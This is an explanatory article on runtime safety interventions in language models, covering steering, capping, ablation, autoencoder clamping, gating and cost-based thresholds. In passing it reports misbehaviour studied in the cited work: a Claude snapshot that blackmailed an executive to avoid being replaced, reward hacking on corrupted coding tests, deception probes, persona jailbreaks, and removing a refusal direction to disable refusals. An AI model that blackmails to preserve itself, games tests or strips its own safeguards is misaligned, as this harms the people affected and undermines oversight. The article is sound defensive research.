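# Soft and Hard Runtime Interventions on Safety Features: Choosing Between Them When Errors Cost Different Amounts

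## What it means to edit a safety feature while a model runs

A runtime intervention changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while writing an answer, without changing its trained weights. In AI safety, the aim is usually to prevent harmful output. Researchers find a pattern inside the model that accompanies harmful behaviour and weaken it, or find one that accompanies refusal and strengthen it. A soft intervention weakens a harmful pattern, while a hard intervention removes it completely. Soft interventions generally let more harmful output through and hard ones generally do more damage to harmless work, so the choice depends on how serious each failure is.

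### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then passes these lists through a series of layers. At each layer, the model mixes in information from earlier tokens, computes an adjustment to each token's list and adds it. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that is common in this research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is 4,096 numbers long. The larger Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

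Each layer computes only from the output of the layers before it, so changing an activation in one layer changes everything computed in later layers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) represents the model as a chain of functions and an intervention as another function inserted into that chain.

An activation carries a great deal besides the feature being edited. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the directions along which a model's adopted character varies, from consultant to ghost. In ordinary chats, those directions accounted for between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the reply, and an edit that also changes it worsens the model's ordinary performance.

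### Features and how people find them

The 4,096 numbers in an activation can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where a direction is a fixed mix of the coordinates. A feature is a direction that tracks a recognisable concept or behaviour. Its level on a given token is how far the activation extends along that direction. A safety feature is one whose level affects whether the model behaves harmfully.

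The simplest way to find a feature is to collect two sets of texts that differ in the concept, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The results also reflected unrelated material, so they removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

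A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. The probe learns the weights, which form a direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception on Llama-3.1-8B using 306 true facts. Each fact appeared twice in the same words, once under an instruction calling the assistant honest and once under one calling it deceptive. Several probes separated the two cases perfectly on facts held back from training, but on unfamiliar scenarios the best probe ranked a deceptive example above an honest one only about 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

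A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train without labelled examples. It learns to convert each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, and then to rebuild the activation from that list. Each entry in the list is a unit with its own direction. Many units track something a person can name, so researchers also call the units features. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has about 131,000 units, with 64 active at a time.

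Researchers still have to search those units for the useful ones. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, using an autoencoder with 24,576 units. They recorded which units were active while the model refused a single request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 were active on two or more tokens. The researchers then forced candidates to high values on 250 test prompts and kept the unit that raised refusals most consistently.

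That last step is necessary because a direction that detects a behaviour well may be poor at changing it. The standard way to change a behaviour is steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. Bajwa and Poesio found that trained probes detected deception and the recognition of high-stakes situations best, while differences of averages steered them best. The pattern reversed for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). However, they measured steering by the model's yes-or-no verdict on a transcript, and on the unfamiliar deception tests the text the model wrote barely changed. They also steered the model only towards each behaviour, so they did not test how well any of these directions would suppress one.

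### Harm-promoting and protective features

The natural edit is to weaken or remove safety features that push a model towards harm, and to strengthen those that hold it back.

The best-known harm-promoting feature comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after further training on narrow bad material, such as insecure code or wrong advice on car maintenance. They used an autoencoder with 2.1 million units to compare the model before and after that training. They then steered with each of the 1,000 units whose levels had risen most, and found ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting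 it from the malicious versions suppressed the misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

Refusal features, like the one O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3 Mini, are the standard example of a protective feature. The direction described in *The Assistant Axis* is also protective. It runs from a model's default helpful-assistant character to all the other characters it can play, and activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

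You can't tell which kind a feature is from its name alone. Anthropic's summary of the emotion research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it. The snapshot resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. As expected, steering with the "desperate" direction raised that rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. But turning down "nervous" also raised it. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, while strong steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A feature's effect therefore has to be tested, and at more than one steering strength.

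Much of the published safety work strengthens protective features. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes activation steering for safety as injecting a refusal direction into the model. A few methods also suppress harmful features. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets harm-promoting units to zero and raises refusal units in the same pass. On harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, this cut the harmful response rate of a small Qwen model from 90% to 26%. Neither step did as well alone. Zeroing reduced harmful answers but often didn't produce a clear refusal, and raising refusal units left many harmful answers intact.

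The first thing to check about any result in this field is which kind of feature the researchers moved, and which way. The nearest counterpart to deleting a harm-promoting feature is forcing a protective one to a high fixed value, but the two may not do equal damage. Deleting a protective feature is an attack; for example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that removing a direction drawn from eleven sets of refusals made the models stop refusing across the board.

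### Why edit at runtime at all

The alternative to a runtime edit is to retrain the model or edit its weights permanently. Ding and colleagues object that content policies keep changing, that repeated retraining is expensive, and that permanent edits can have side effects that are hard to predict or reverse. An operator can add a runtime edit without retraining and switch it off to restore the original model. Runtime methods can also be used alongside safety training. *BarrierSteer* (2026) presents them as an extra layer of defence, since adversarial prompts still get past safety-trained models.

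The expense of retraining is not always a strong reason to edit at runtime instead. Wang and colleagues also repaired a corrupted GPT-4o by ordinary training on about 120 samples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. They warn that this result applies to one specific kind of misalignment. Still, a developer whose model has a known and permanent defect should probably try retraining first, and can undo the retraining too if the old weights are kept. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) lists problems with runtime editing, including lost performance, added computing time and difficulty steering some concepts at all.

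A runtime edit can have a different setting for each request, acting at full strength in one conversation and not at all in the next. Retraining does not readily offer this flexibility, which seems to be the best reason to accept the drawbacks of runtime edits.

### Two ways to be wrong

An intervention can fail by letting a harmful answer through (a miss) or by acting on a harmless request (an unnecessary intervention). The usefulness lost through an unnecessary intervention is called the benign cost.

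O'Brien and colleagues clearly show one error falling as the other rises. They held their refusal feature at a fixed value on every prompt. The refusal figures below come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes adversarial ones. The last two columns show accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Refusal feature | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
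|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Forced to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Forced to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Going from 10 to 12 caught about five more unsafe prompts in every hundred and turned away about 28 more safe ones. The two right-hand columns are in some ways more worrying. The model never refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal does not explain the falling scores; it was simply getting more answers wrong. Benign cost therefore includes bad answers as well as withheld ones, and anyone who counts only refusals will underestimate it. (This is a protective feature pushed up, so the numbers show the shape of the trade-off and not what ablating a harm-promoting feature would cost.)

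Whether the higher setting is worth it depends on how bad each kind of error is and how many requests are harmful. Common practice is cruder. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the tuning as ad hoc and notes that too little steering fails to change behaviour, while too much degrades performance.

### Strength and trigger are separate settings

People use "soft" and "hard" for two different things, and mixing them up causes real confusion.

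An edit's strength is how much of the feature it removes when it acts, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Attenuation reduces a feature's level without removing it, while ablation removes the feature's contribution by setting it to zero or to a fixed average.

The other is the trigger, which consists of a detector and a gate. The detector, often a linear probe, scores how likely an input is to lead to harm, and the gate turns that score into a decision to intervene. The gate can be on/off, as in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), whose method, CAST, steers only when a score passes a threshold. CAST includes this condition because steering without one made models refuse every instruction. The gate can also be graded, as in the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, where a probe's estimated probability sets how much of the edit each token receives. *GAPS*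 (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) covers both designs with one formula that multiplies separate factors for strength and gate. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also controls strength and gate separately.

The fraction of the feature removed is the gate value multiplied by the edit strength, so either kind of gate can be combined with any strength. Suppose a full ablation has a graded gate, and a doubtful request produces a gate value of 0.3. The model loses 30% of the feature. If a half-strength attenuation has an on/off gate instead, and the same request just crosses the threshold, the model loses 50%. The "hard" intervention removes less of the feature in this case, so the label "soft" is of little use unless it is clear whether it describes the gate or the strength.

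Changing an edit's trigger can matter a great deal even when its strength stays the same. Ding and colleagues tested their edit, which included full ablation, with and without a gate that switches it on or off based on the prompt. The edit caused unintended changes to 26.4% of outputs outside its target without the gate and 0.1% with it, while the harmful response rate hardly moved (26.3% without, 26.7% with). The gate also kept refusals near their original level on safe prompts that shared the harmful prompts' subject matter. That is a harder test than telling exam questions from disguised criminal requests, which should be easy because they look so different.

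Capping does not fit the scheme neatly, because the feature's own level triggers the edit. When the level leaves a chosen range, a cap moves it back to the edge of that range. Lu and colleagues used a cap to keep the assistant direction from falling below a floor, and cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on their four capability benchmarks. The method depends on where the floor is set. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set on English text do not transfer to other languages.

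## Ways to weaken or remove a feature

Unlike a cap, steering with a fixed vector acts on every token. This matters because most requests to a deployed model are harmless, and much of the damage to them comes from what an edit does when the harmful feature is weak or missing. Several of the operations below make exactly the same change to a strongly harmful activation but affect a harmless one very differently.

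### Six operations on one small vector

In a simplified example, an activation h has three numbers instead of 4,096, and a harm-promoting feature has the unit direction (a direction of length 1) v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The feature's level is then the dot product v·h, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For h = (10, 5, 2), the level is 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, a strong reading. For h = (4, −3, 2), it is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, so the feature is absent. Subtracting 10v from the first activation gives the second, so the two differ only in the feature.

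Proportional scaling removes a share s of the feature's current level by replacing h with h − s(v·h)v. At s = 0.5, the strong activation loses 5v, which is (3, 4, 0), and becomes (7, 1, 2). Zero ablation uses the same formula with s = 1, so it removes all of 10v and leaves (4, −3, 2). Neither method changes the absent activation, because v·h is zero there.

Steering away from a feature subtracts the same amount α from the feature's level in every activation, giving h − αv. With α = 5, the strong activation again becomes (7, 1, 2). The activation where the feature is absent becomes (1, −7, 2), which has a level of −5, and the feature might never reach that level on natural text.

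A cap with a ceiling τ removes only the part of the feature above τ, giving h − max(0, v·h − τ)v. A ceiling of 5 also turns the strong activation into (7, 1, 2), and it doesn't change the activation where the feature is absent. For a protective feature, the cap becomes a floor, h + max(0, τ − v·h)v, which raises the feature to τ when it falls below that level.

Mean ablation replaces the feature's level with its average μ over some set of texts, which gives h − (v·h − μ)v. If the average is 2, both activations become (5.2, −1.4, 2).

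Clamping sets a sparse-autoencoder unit to a chosen value. If the autoencoder computes a value a for the unit, clamping it to k adds (k − a) times the unit's direction to the activation. For simplicity, let that direction be v, and let a equal the level when the level is positive and zero otherwise. (Real autoencoders learn separate weights for computing a unit's value and for rebuilding the activation from it, so a and the level differ somewhat.) Clamping the unit to 0 then has the same effect as zero ablation when the level is positive. Some researchers clamp the unit to a negative value whenever it is active, which pushes the level below zero.

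| Operation | Formula | Feature strong: (10, 5, 2) becomes | Feature absent: (4, −3, 2) becomes | Distance moved, strong / absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, s = 0.5 | h − s(v·h)v | (7, 1, 2) | (4, −3, 2) | 5 / 0 |
| Subtracting a fixed vector, α = 5 | h − αv | (7, 1, 2) | (1, −7, 2) | 5 / 5 |
| Capping at τ = 5 | h − max(0, v·h − τ)v | (7, 1, 2) | (4, −3, 2) | 5 / 0 |
| Zero ablation | h − (v·h)v | (4, −3, 2) | (4, −3, 2) | 10 / 0 |
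| Mean ablation, μ = 2 | h − (v·h − μ)v | (5.2, −1.4, 2) | (5.2, −1.4, 2) | 8 / 2 |
| Clamping to k = −5 when active | h + (k − a)v if a > 0 | (1, −7, 2) | (4, −3, 2) | 15 / 0 |

When the feature's level is zero, scaling and zero ablation do nothing, mean ablation moves the activation to the average, and the fixed vector changes the activation as much as it would change a harmful one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) describe scaling and ablation as self-gating, because the size of the edit depends on the feature's level. In a real model, an absent feature's level is rarely exactly zero, so scaling and zero ablation slightly change activations even on harmless text. They also raise negative levels towards zero, which a ceiling does not.

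Scaling and capping agree in the table only because the level is 10. At a level of 4, half-strength scaling leaves 2 and a cap of 5 leaves all 4. At a level of 40, scaling leaves 20 and the cap leaves 5. Above its ceiling τ, a cap is equivalent to scaling with a strength of 1 − τ/(v·h), where v·h is the level. This strength is 0.5 at a level of 10 and 0.875 at 40. A cap therefore changes mild readings little or not at all and comes close to ablating extreme ones, which makes sense if extreme readings are the dangerous ones.

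The operations also behave differently when repeated at several layers. If the layers in between don't change the feature, halving it twice leaves a quarter of the original level, subtracting 5 twice removes 10, and a second cap at the same ceiling has no further effect. Real layers do write to the feature and can rebuild it after an ablation, so later caps can still reduce it, but repeated caps cannot add up to a huge change the way fixed vectors can.

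### What an edit does to other features

Edits along v also change every other feature whose direction overlaps with v. For example, if a second, harmless feature has the direction w = (1, 0, 0), its level is the first number in the activation and its overlap with v is 0.6. Ablating the harmful feature cuts the harmless one from 10 to 4, and half-strength scaling cuts it from 10 to 7. In general, the harmless feature falls by s × (v·h) × (v·w), the product of the strength, the harmful feature's level and the overlap. Half-strength scaling therefore halves the side effect inside the activation, although the quality of the model's answers need not change in proportion.

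Even features that should be opposites can overlap in this way. Meek and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating the test instead of doing the task. They took one direction from passages where a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated on a coding task and another from passages where it declined to cheat. The overlap was 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of passage tend to come when the model is about to finish. Removing 10 units of the cheating direction would also remove 3.5 units of the declining direction, so they steered along the difference between the two directions instead. Given the overlap, a push of 10 units away from cheating along that difference would lower the cheating level by about 5.7 and raise the declining level by the same amount.

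Ablation has another side effect in models that rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it, as most current models do. Zero ablation shortens the strong activation from a length of about 11.4 to about 5.4. Ablation doesn't change the third number itself, but after rescaling, that number is about twice as large as it would be without ablation.

### Zero or the average

Zero ablation assumes that a feature's value is zero when the feature is off. This is usually true of an autoencoder unit, since training pushes nearly all units to zero on any given token. It need not be true of a direction computed by subtracting one average activation from another. The value along such a direction includes anything else in the activation that points the same way, so it may be well above or below zero on ordinary text.

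Suppose that the level along v is between 18 and 22 for harmless text, with an average of 20, and about 30 for harmful text. Zero ablation then moves a harmless activation by about 20, to a level that the later layers never received in training, so their response is hard to predict. Replacing the level with the harmless average moves a harmful activation by about 10 and a harmless one by at most 2, so the mean is clearly the safer value in this case. Proportional scaling has the same defect as zero ablation because it shrinks the level towards zero. At half strength, it would take harmless text from 20 to 10. Shrinking towards the harmless average μ instead, with h − s(v·h − μ)v, fixes this and becomes mean ablation at s = 1.

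The average must come from harmless text. If half the texts behind it were harmful, it would be 25, and the edit would leave part of the feature in place while adding some of it to every harmless activation. An average can also be a value the feature never takes, such as 20 for a feature that is always either 0 or 40. Zero is a better choice than the average for an autoencoder unit that fires at a level of 10 on one token in a hundred, because the average is 0.1 and mean ablation would slightly activate the unit on the 99 tokens where it was off.

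Whether a push is large depends on how much activations normally vary along its direction. A push of 5 is small when the normal spread is 50 and very large when it is 1. Meek and colleagues therefore measure a push in units of the normal spread along that direction, given the rest of the activation, and average it over all tokens, counting untouched tokens as zero.

Removing every positive reading on a direction of this kind may not remove the behaviour. In their experiments, a ceiling of 0 did this, but the model still cheated in 10% of runs. With ceilings of −12 and −16, it did not cheat in any of the 60 runs at each setting. Negative readings on their direction indicate that the model is leaning towards declining, so the lower ceilings removed the tendency to cheat and also pushed the model towards the opposite behaviour.

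### Does capping do less damage than a fixed vector?

Meek and colleagues give three reasons to expect that it does: a cap makes smaller changes, affects fewer tokens, and confines the activation to a range that developers can test in advance. They compared the two operations on 30 coding tasks, with two runs of each. One version of the tasks had corrupted tests that the model could pass only by cheating. The original version measured whether the model could still program.

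| Edit at layer 35 | Cheated on corrupted tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Ceiling of 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Ceiling of −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Ceiling of −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Fixed subtraction of 2 | 3% | 72% |
| Fixed subtraction of 6 | 0% | 77% |
| Fixed subtraction of 8 | 0% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, and the 90% confidence intervals in the right-hand column extend about ten points either way, so none of those differences means much. Fixed subtraction did about as well as capping, possibly because both versions were long coding tasks, very close to the text from which the researchers had drawn the direction. The worked vector suggests that a fixed push does the most damage on unrelated requests, which this comparison didn't include. A low ceiling also loses much of its selectivity because it acts on more tokens. A ceiling below every natural reading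 would set the level to a constant everywhere, as mean ablation does.

A second test used 309 prompts in ordinary language, with directions that the researchers found by optimisation instead of by subtracting averages. Without an edit the model cheated on 42% of prompts and gave a degenerate answer to 4%. The strictest cap brought cheating down to 18%, with 8% degenerate answers. A fixed push of 24 did better on both counts (12% and 6%), and a push of 28 cut cheating to 6% at the price of 11% degenerate answers. The geometric argument for caps still seems right, but these experiments give no sign that caps pay off in practice. (A written set of rules against cheating, added to the prompt, did about as well as either on the coding tasks, though one hostile sentence from the user undid most of its effect.)

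### The cap on the assistant direction

The best-documented soft intervention is the cap that Lu and colleagues placed on the assistant direction, in a study released in January 2026 and published at ICML 2026. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum, τ, for an activation's level along that direction. It replaces the activation h with h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0), where v is the assistant direction and v·h is the level. If the level is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and τ = 5, the activation (4, −3, 2) would become (7, 1, 2), and (10, 5, 2) would stay the same.

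To place the floor, the researchers recorded levels from 912,000 samples in which the models answered questions either as themselves or as some other character. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those levels. For every setting they plotted the fall in harmful answers against the change in ability, and the 25th percentile gave the best trade-offs. It also fell close to the average level of ordinary assistant replies, which they took as a sign that the model's typical value makes a reasonable floor. (This is a strangely low rank for the average assistant reply, since most of the samples were role-play and the assistant sits near one end of the axis. Anyone repeating the work should check from which end the percentiles count.)

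If the floor is set at the average for ordinary replies, and those replies spread evenly around it, about half of them fall below the floor and the cap nudges them too. Anthropic's summary of the research describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour untouched. That is probably fair about the size of the nudges, but less so about how often they happen. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets the floor differently. It records levels while the model describes a concept in coherent English and while it acts the concept out, then puts the floor midway between the tails of the two distributions.

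Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. They tried bands at various depths, with 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best bands were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Meek and colleagues got their results from a single layer, so the need for a band may depend on the feature or the model.

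The safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks from a collection covering 44 categories of harm. Each paired an instruction to play a harmful character with a question that invites a harmful answer. The three models in the study (the third was Gemma 2 27B) gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without the character instruction and 65% to 89% of the time with it. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human judge's in 91.6% of a sample of 200.

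The researchers used four benchmarks to test whether the cap reduced the model's capabilities: 541 problems on following instructions (IFEval), 1,400 on general knowledge (MMLU Pro), 1,000 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and 171 on emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that the cap might weaken softer skills. They applied the cap to every token, and some scores rose slightly.

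The paper reports that harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, but other accounts put the fall at about half. Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%, and a news article, *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, lists rates that fell from 83% to 41% for Qwen (a 51% reduction) and from 65% to 33% for Llama (49%). The paper repeats its figure in the caption to its main results and does not explain the discrepancy. Most likely, "about half" comes from the plotted rates for each model, while 60% is a looser description of the setting the researchers selected. "About half" is the safer figure because it follows from the rates before and after the edit.

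Even that may be a little optimistic, since the researchers tried many settings and chose the one that did best on these same prompts and benchmarks. They then tested that setting by replaying a few long conversations with the user's messages unchanged. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model encouraged the belief, while the capped one hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap it recognised the messages as signs of serious distress.

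The finding of no measured loss should be read with some care. The researchers chose a setting by adding up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. Small changes are also hard to interpret, since switching to a faster software library in a related experiment was enough to lower scores by 2 to 3%. A bigger problem is that none of the benchmarks tests fiction or harmless role-play, although the researchers also found that requests for a particular authorial voice move a model away from the assistant end. The floor would act most on these harmless requests, and any resulting loss of quality remains unmeasured.

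### Clamping autoencoder units to block dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means making a model unable to use certain knowledge. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues tried to do this at runtime in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, for knowledge related to biological weapons. Later work on the idea includes *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

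They used an autoencoder with about 16,000 units at layer 7. To find the relevant units, they counted how often each one fired on hazardous biology texts and on safe ones. They discarded any unit that fired on more than a tiny fraction of safe tokens (0.01%, for instance) and, from the rest, kept those that fired most often on the hazardous texts.

An earlier version of the method clamped such units to a negative value whenever they read above zero, which had considerable side effects. Khoriaty and colleagues raised the threshold slightly so that faint readings would not trigger the clamp, and called the result Clamp Prime. Their best version clamped five units to −300. A second method, Refusal Clamp, uses the hazardous units only as a trigger. If any of ten units reads above 0.05, it sets a different unit, one associated with refusal, to −500.

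The researchers tested both on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and on 725 harmless questions about history, geography, human ageing and computer science. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They compared both with RMU, which retrains a model to produce random activations on hazardous text.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Harmless subjects | Combined score |
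|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU (retraining) | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps on harmless questions by the share that it loses on hazardous ones. Refusal Clamp narrowly has the best combined score, but the score weights both kinds of error equally. Compared with Clamp Prime, Refusal Clamp brings accuracy on hazardous questions 2.7 points closer to chance but gets about 12 more of the 725 harmless questions wrong. An operator who cares a great deal about dangerous biology would accept that trade-off, but one who runs a homework service might not.

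Refusal Clamp's name is misleading, because the method pushes the refusal unit down. It sets the unit to −500, although the unit's value never naturally falls below zero. When the researchers attacked the edited model with strings of text optimised to extract a hazardous answer, it produced gibberish. The method therefore seems to work by wrecking the model's output once the trigger fires, which makes it a very hard intervention. Harmless requests are unaffected only if they do not set off the trigger, so false alarms presumably cause most of the lost accuracy on harmless questions.

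The comparison with RMU is not quite even, because the researchers chose the clamped units by contrasting hazardous biology with safe biology but trained RMU to preserve general encyclopaedia text. They acknowledge that this probably makes clamping look better on subjects close to biology, such as human ageing. Their attack, which they describe as preliminary, failed against both clamping and RMU. They take its failure against RMU as a sign that it was weak, because other researchers have broken established unlearning methods with enough computing power. Anyone who has the model's weights can remove the clamp without an attack by deleting the code that applies it.

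## Putting costs on missed harm and lost usefulness

The combined score for the clamping methods weights both kinds of error equally, which few operators would want. In cost-sensitive decision theory, the operator instead sets a cost for each kind of error, and the system takes the action with the lowest expected cost for each request.

Suppose the operator can only do nothing or ablate a harm-promoting feature. (A partial edit can sometimes beat both, but the extremes are easier to compare first.) A request counts as harmful if the unedited model would answer it harmfully, and as harmless otherwise. Say a missed harmful answer costs 100 units, and ablating on a harmless request costs 4 because it makes the answers somewhat worse on average. Ablation stops 95% of harmful answers, so ablating on a harmful request still costs 5 on average.

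| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Ablate | 5 | 4 |

This table is a cost matrix. It assumes that nobody loses anything of value when ablation spoils an answer that would have been harmful.

### When ablation is worth its cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, calls a cost matrix reasonable if the wrong action costs more than the right one in each column. The matrix here meets that condition, since 100 exceeds 5 and 4 exceeds 0. The operator wouldn't need a detector if ablation did no damage to harmless requests, because they should then always ablate, or if it prevented no harm, because they should then never ablate.

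By similar reasoning, an operator can discard any action that is at least as bad as another action in both columns. In the second test by Meek and colleagues, for example, a fixed push of 24 beat the strictest cap on both measures, so no weighting of the two measures would favour the cap.

When neither action dominates, the choice depends on p, the probability that this particular request would lead to harm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 100p. Ablating has an expected cost of 5p + 4(1 − p). Ablation is therefore cheaper when 4(1 − p) is less than 95p, or

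p/(1 − p) > 4/95.

If p is the probability of harm, M the cost of a miss, e the share of harmful answers that ablation stops, and B the cost of ablation in benign cases, the general rule is to ablate when p/(1 − p) > B/(eM). The left side is the odds of harm, and the right side is the benign cost divided by the harm prevented. Equivalently, the rule is to ablate when p exceeds B/(B + eM), which is 4/99, or 4.04%, for the values used here.

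So the operator should sometimes ablate even when a request is 95% likely to be harmless. Similarly, Elkan points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

All entries in a cost matrix have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan gives an example that breaks this rule, the matrix supplied with a dataset of German bank loans. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 is profit the bank missed, and it should be entered as a gain from lending to someone who repays.

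This mistake makes the bank's totals wrong but doesn't change its decisions. Correcting it lowers both entries in the good-customer column by 1, and Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to a column leaves the best action unchanged. Counting the same loss twice is worse because it can change decisions. If an operator credits the unedited model with 4 for a good answer and also assigns ablation a cost of 4 for losing that answer, the effective benign cost becomes 8 and the threshold rises from 4.04% to 7.8%.

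### What a flag means

The operator has to infer p from the detector's score and the base rate. Suppose the detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. A flag is 90 times as likely on a harmful request as on a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by 90.

At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, the odds start at 1 to 1,999. A flag raises them to 90 to 1,999, which gives p = 4.3%. For a flagged request, the expected cost is 4.31 for doing nothing and 4.04 for ablating, so ablating is slightly better. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same detector's flag gives a p of only 0.9%. The expected cost is then 0.89 for doing nothing and 4.01 for ablating, so doing nothing is better.

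The totals for a million requests show where the money goes, so to speak:

| | Base rate 1 in 2,000 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,995 | 9,999 |
| Cost of never ablating | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of ablating when flagged | 47,230 | 41,446 |
| Cost of always ablating | 4,000,500 | 4,000,100 |

Ablating on flagged requests prevents 85.5% of harmful answers at both base rates, but it reduces total cost by less than 6% at the higher rate and quadruples total cost at the lower one. The break-even base rate is about 1 in 2,140, so if the higher rate were an overestimate by a tenth, ablating would increase total cost. Medical statisticians apply the same test to screening. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) counts a classifier as useful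 only if it does better than both treating everyone and treating no one.

People tend to neglect this effect of rarity, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy, and safety benchmarks can encourage it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions by a model, and adjusts its results to a base rate of 8% to make them more realistic. At 8%, a flag from the detector above would mean an 89% chance of harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so their F1 scores reveal little about how a monitor will behave in use. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught.)

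Tuning a threshold for F1 also ignores how serious each kind of error is. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a safety filter's F1 for classifying prompts was highest at a threshold of 0.60. A similar score for the whole system, covering both harmful and safe requests, was highest at a threshold of 0.74.

Real base rates are hard to find. Dataconomy (2025) reported data from OpenAI suggesting that 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts. The base rate needed here is the share of requests that would lead to harm without an intervention, but this figure counts users, and most of those users' messages are presumably about other things. It also includes conversations that the model handles well.

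The detector's catch rate has to be measured on those same requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, caught only about 5% of 105 held-out harmful requests that got an answer. If the detector in the example caught 5% instead of 90%, the probability of harm given a flag would be 0.25% at a base rate of 1 in 2,000.

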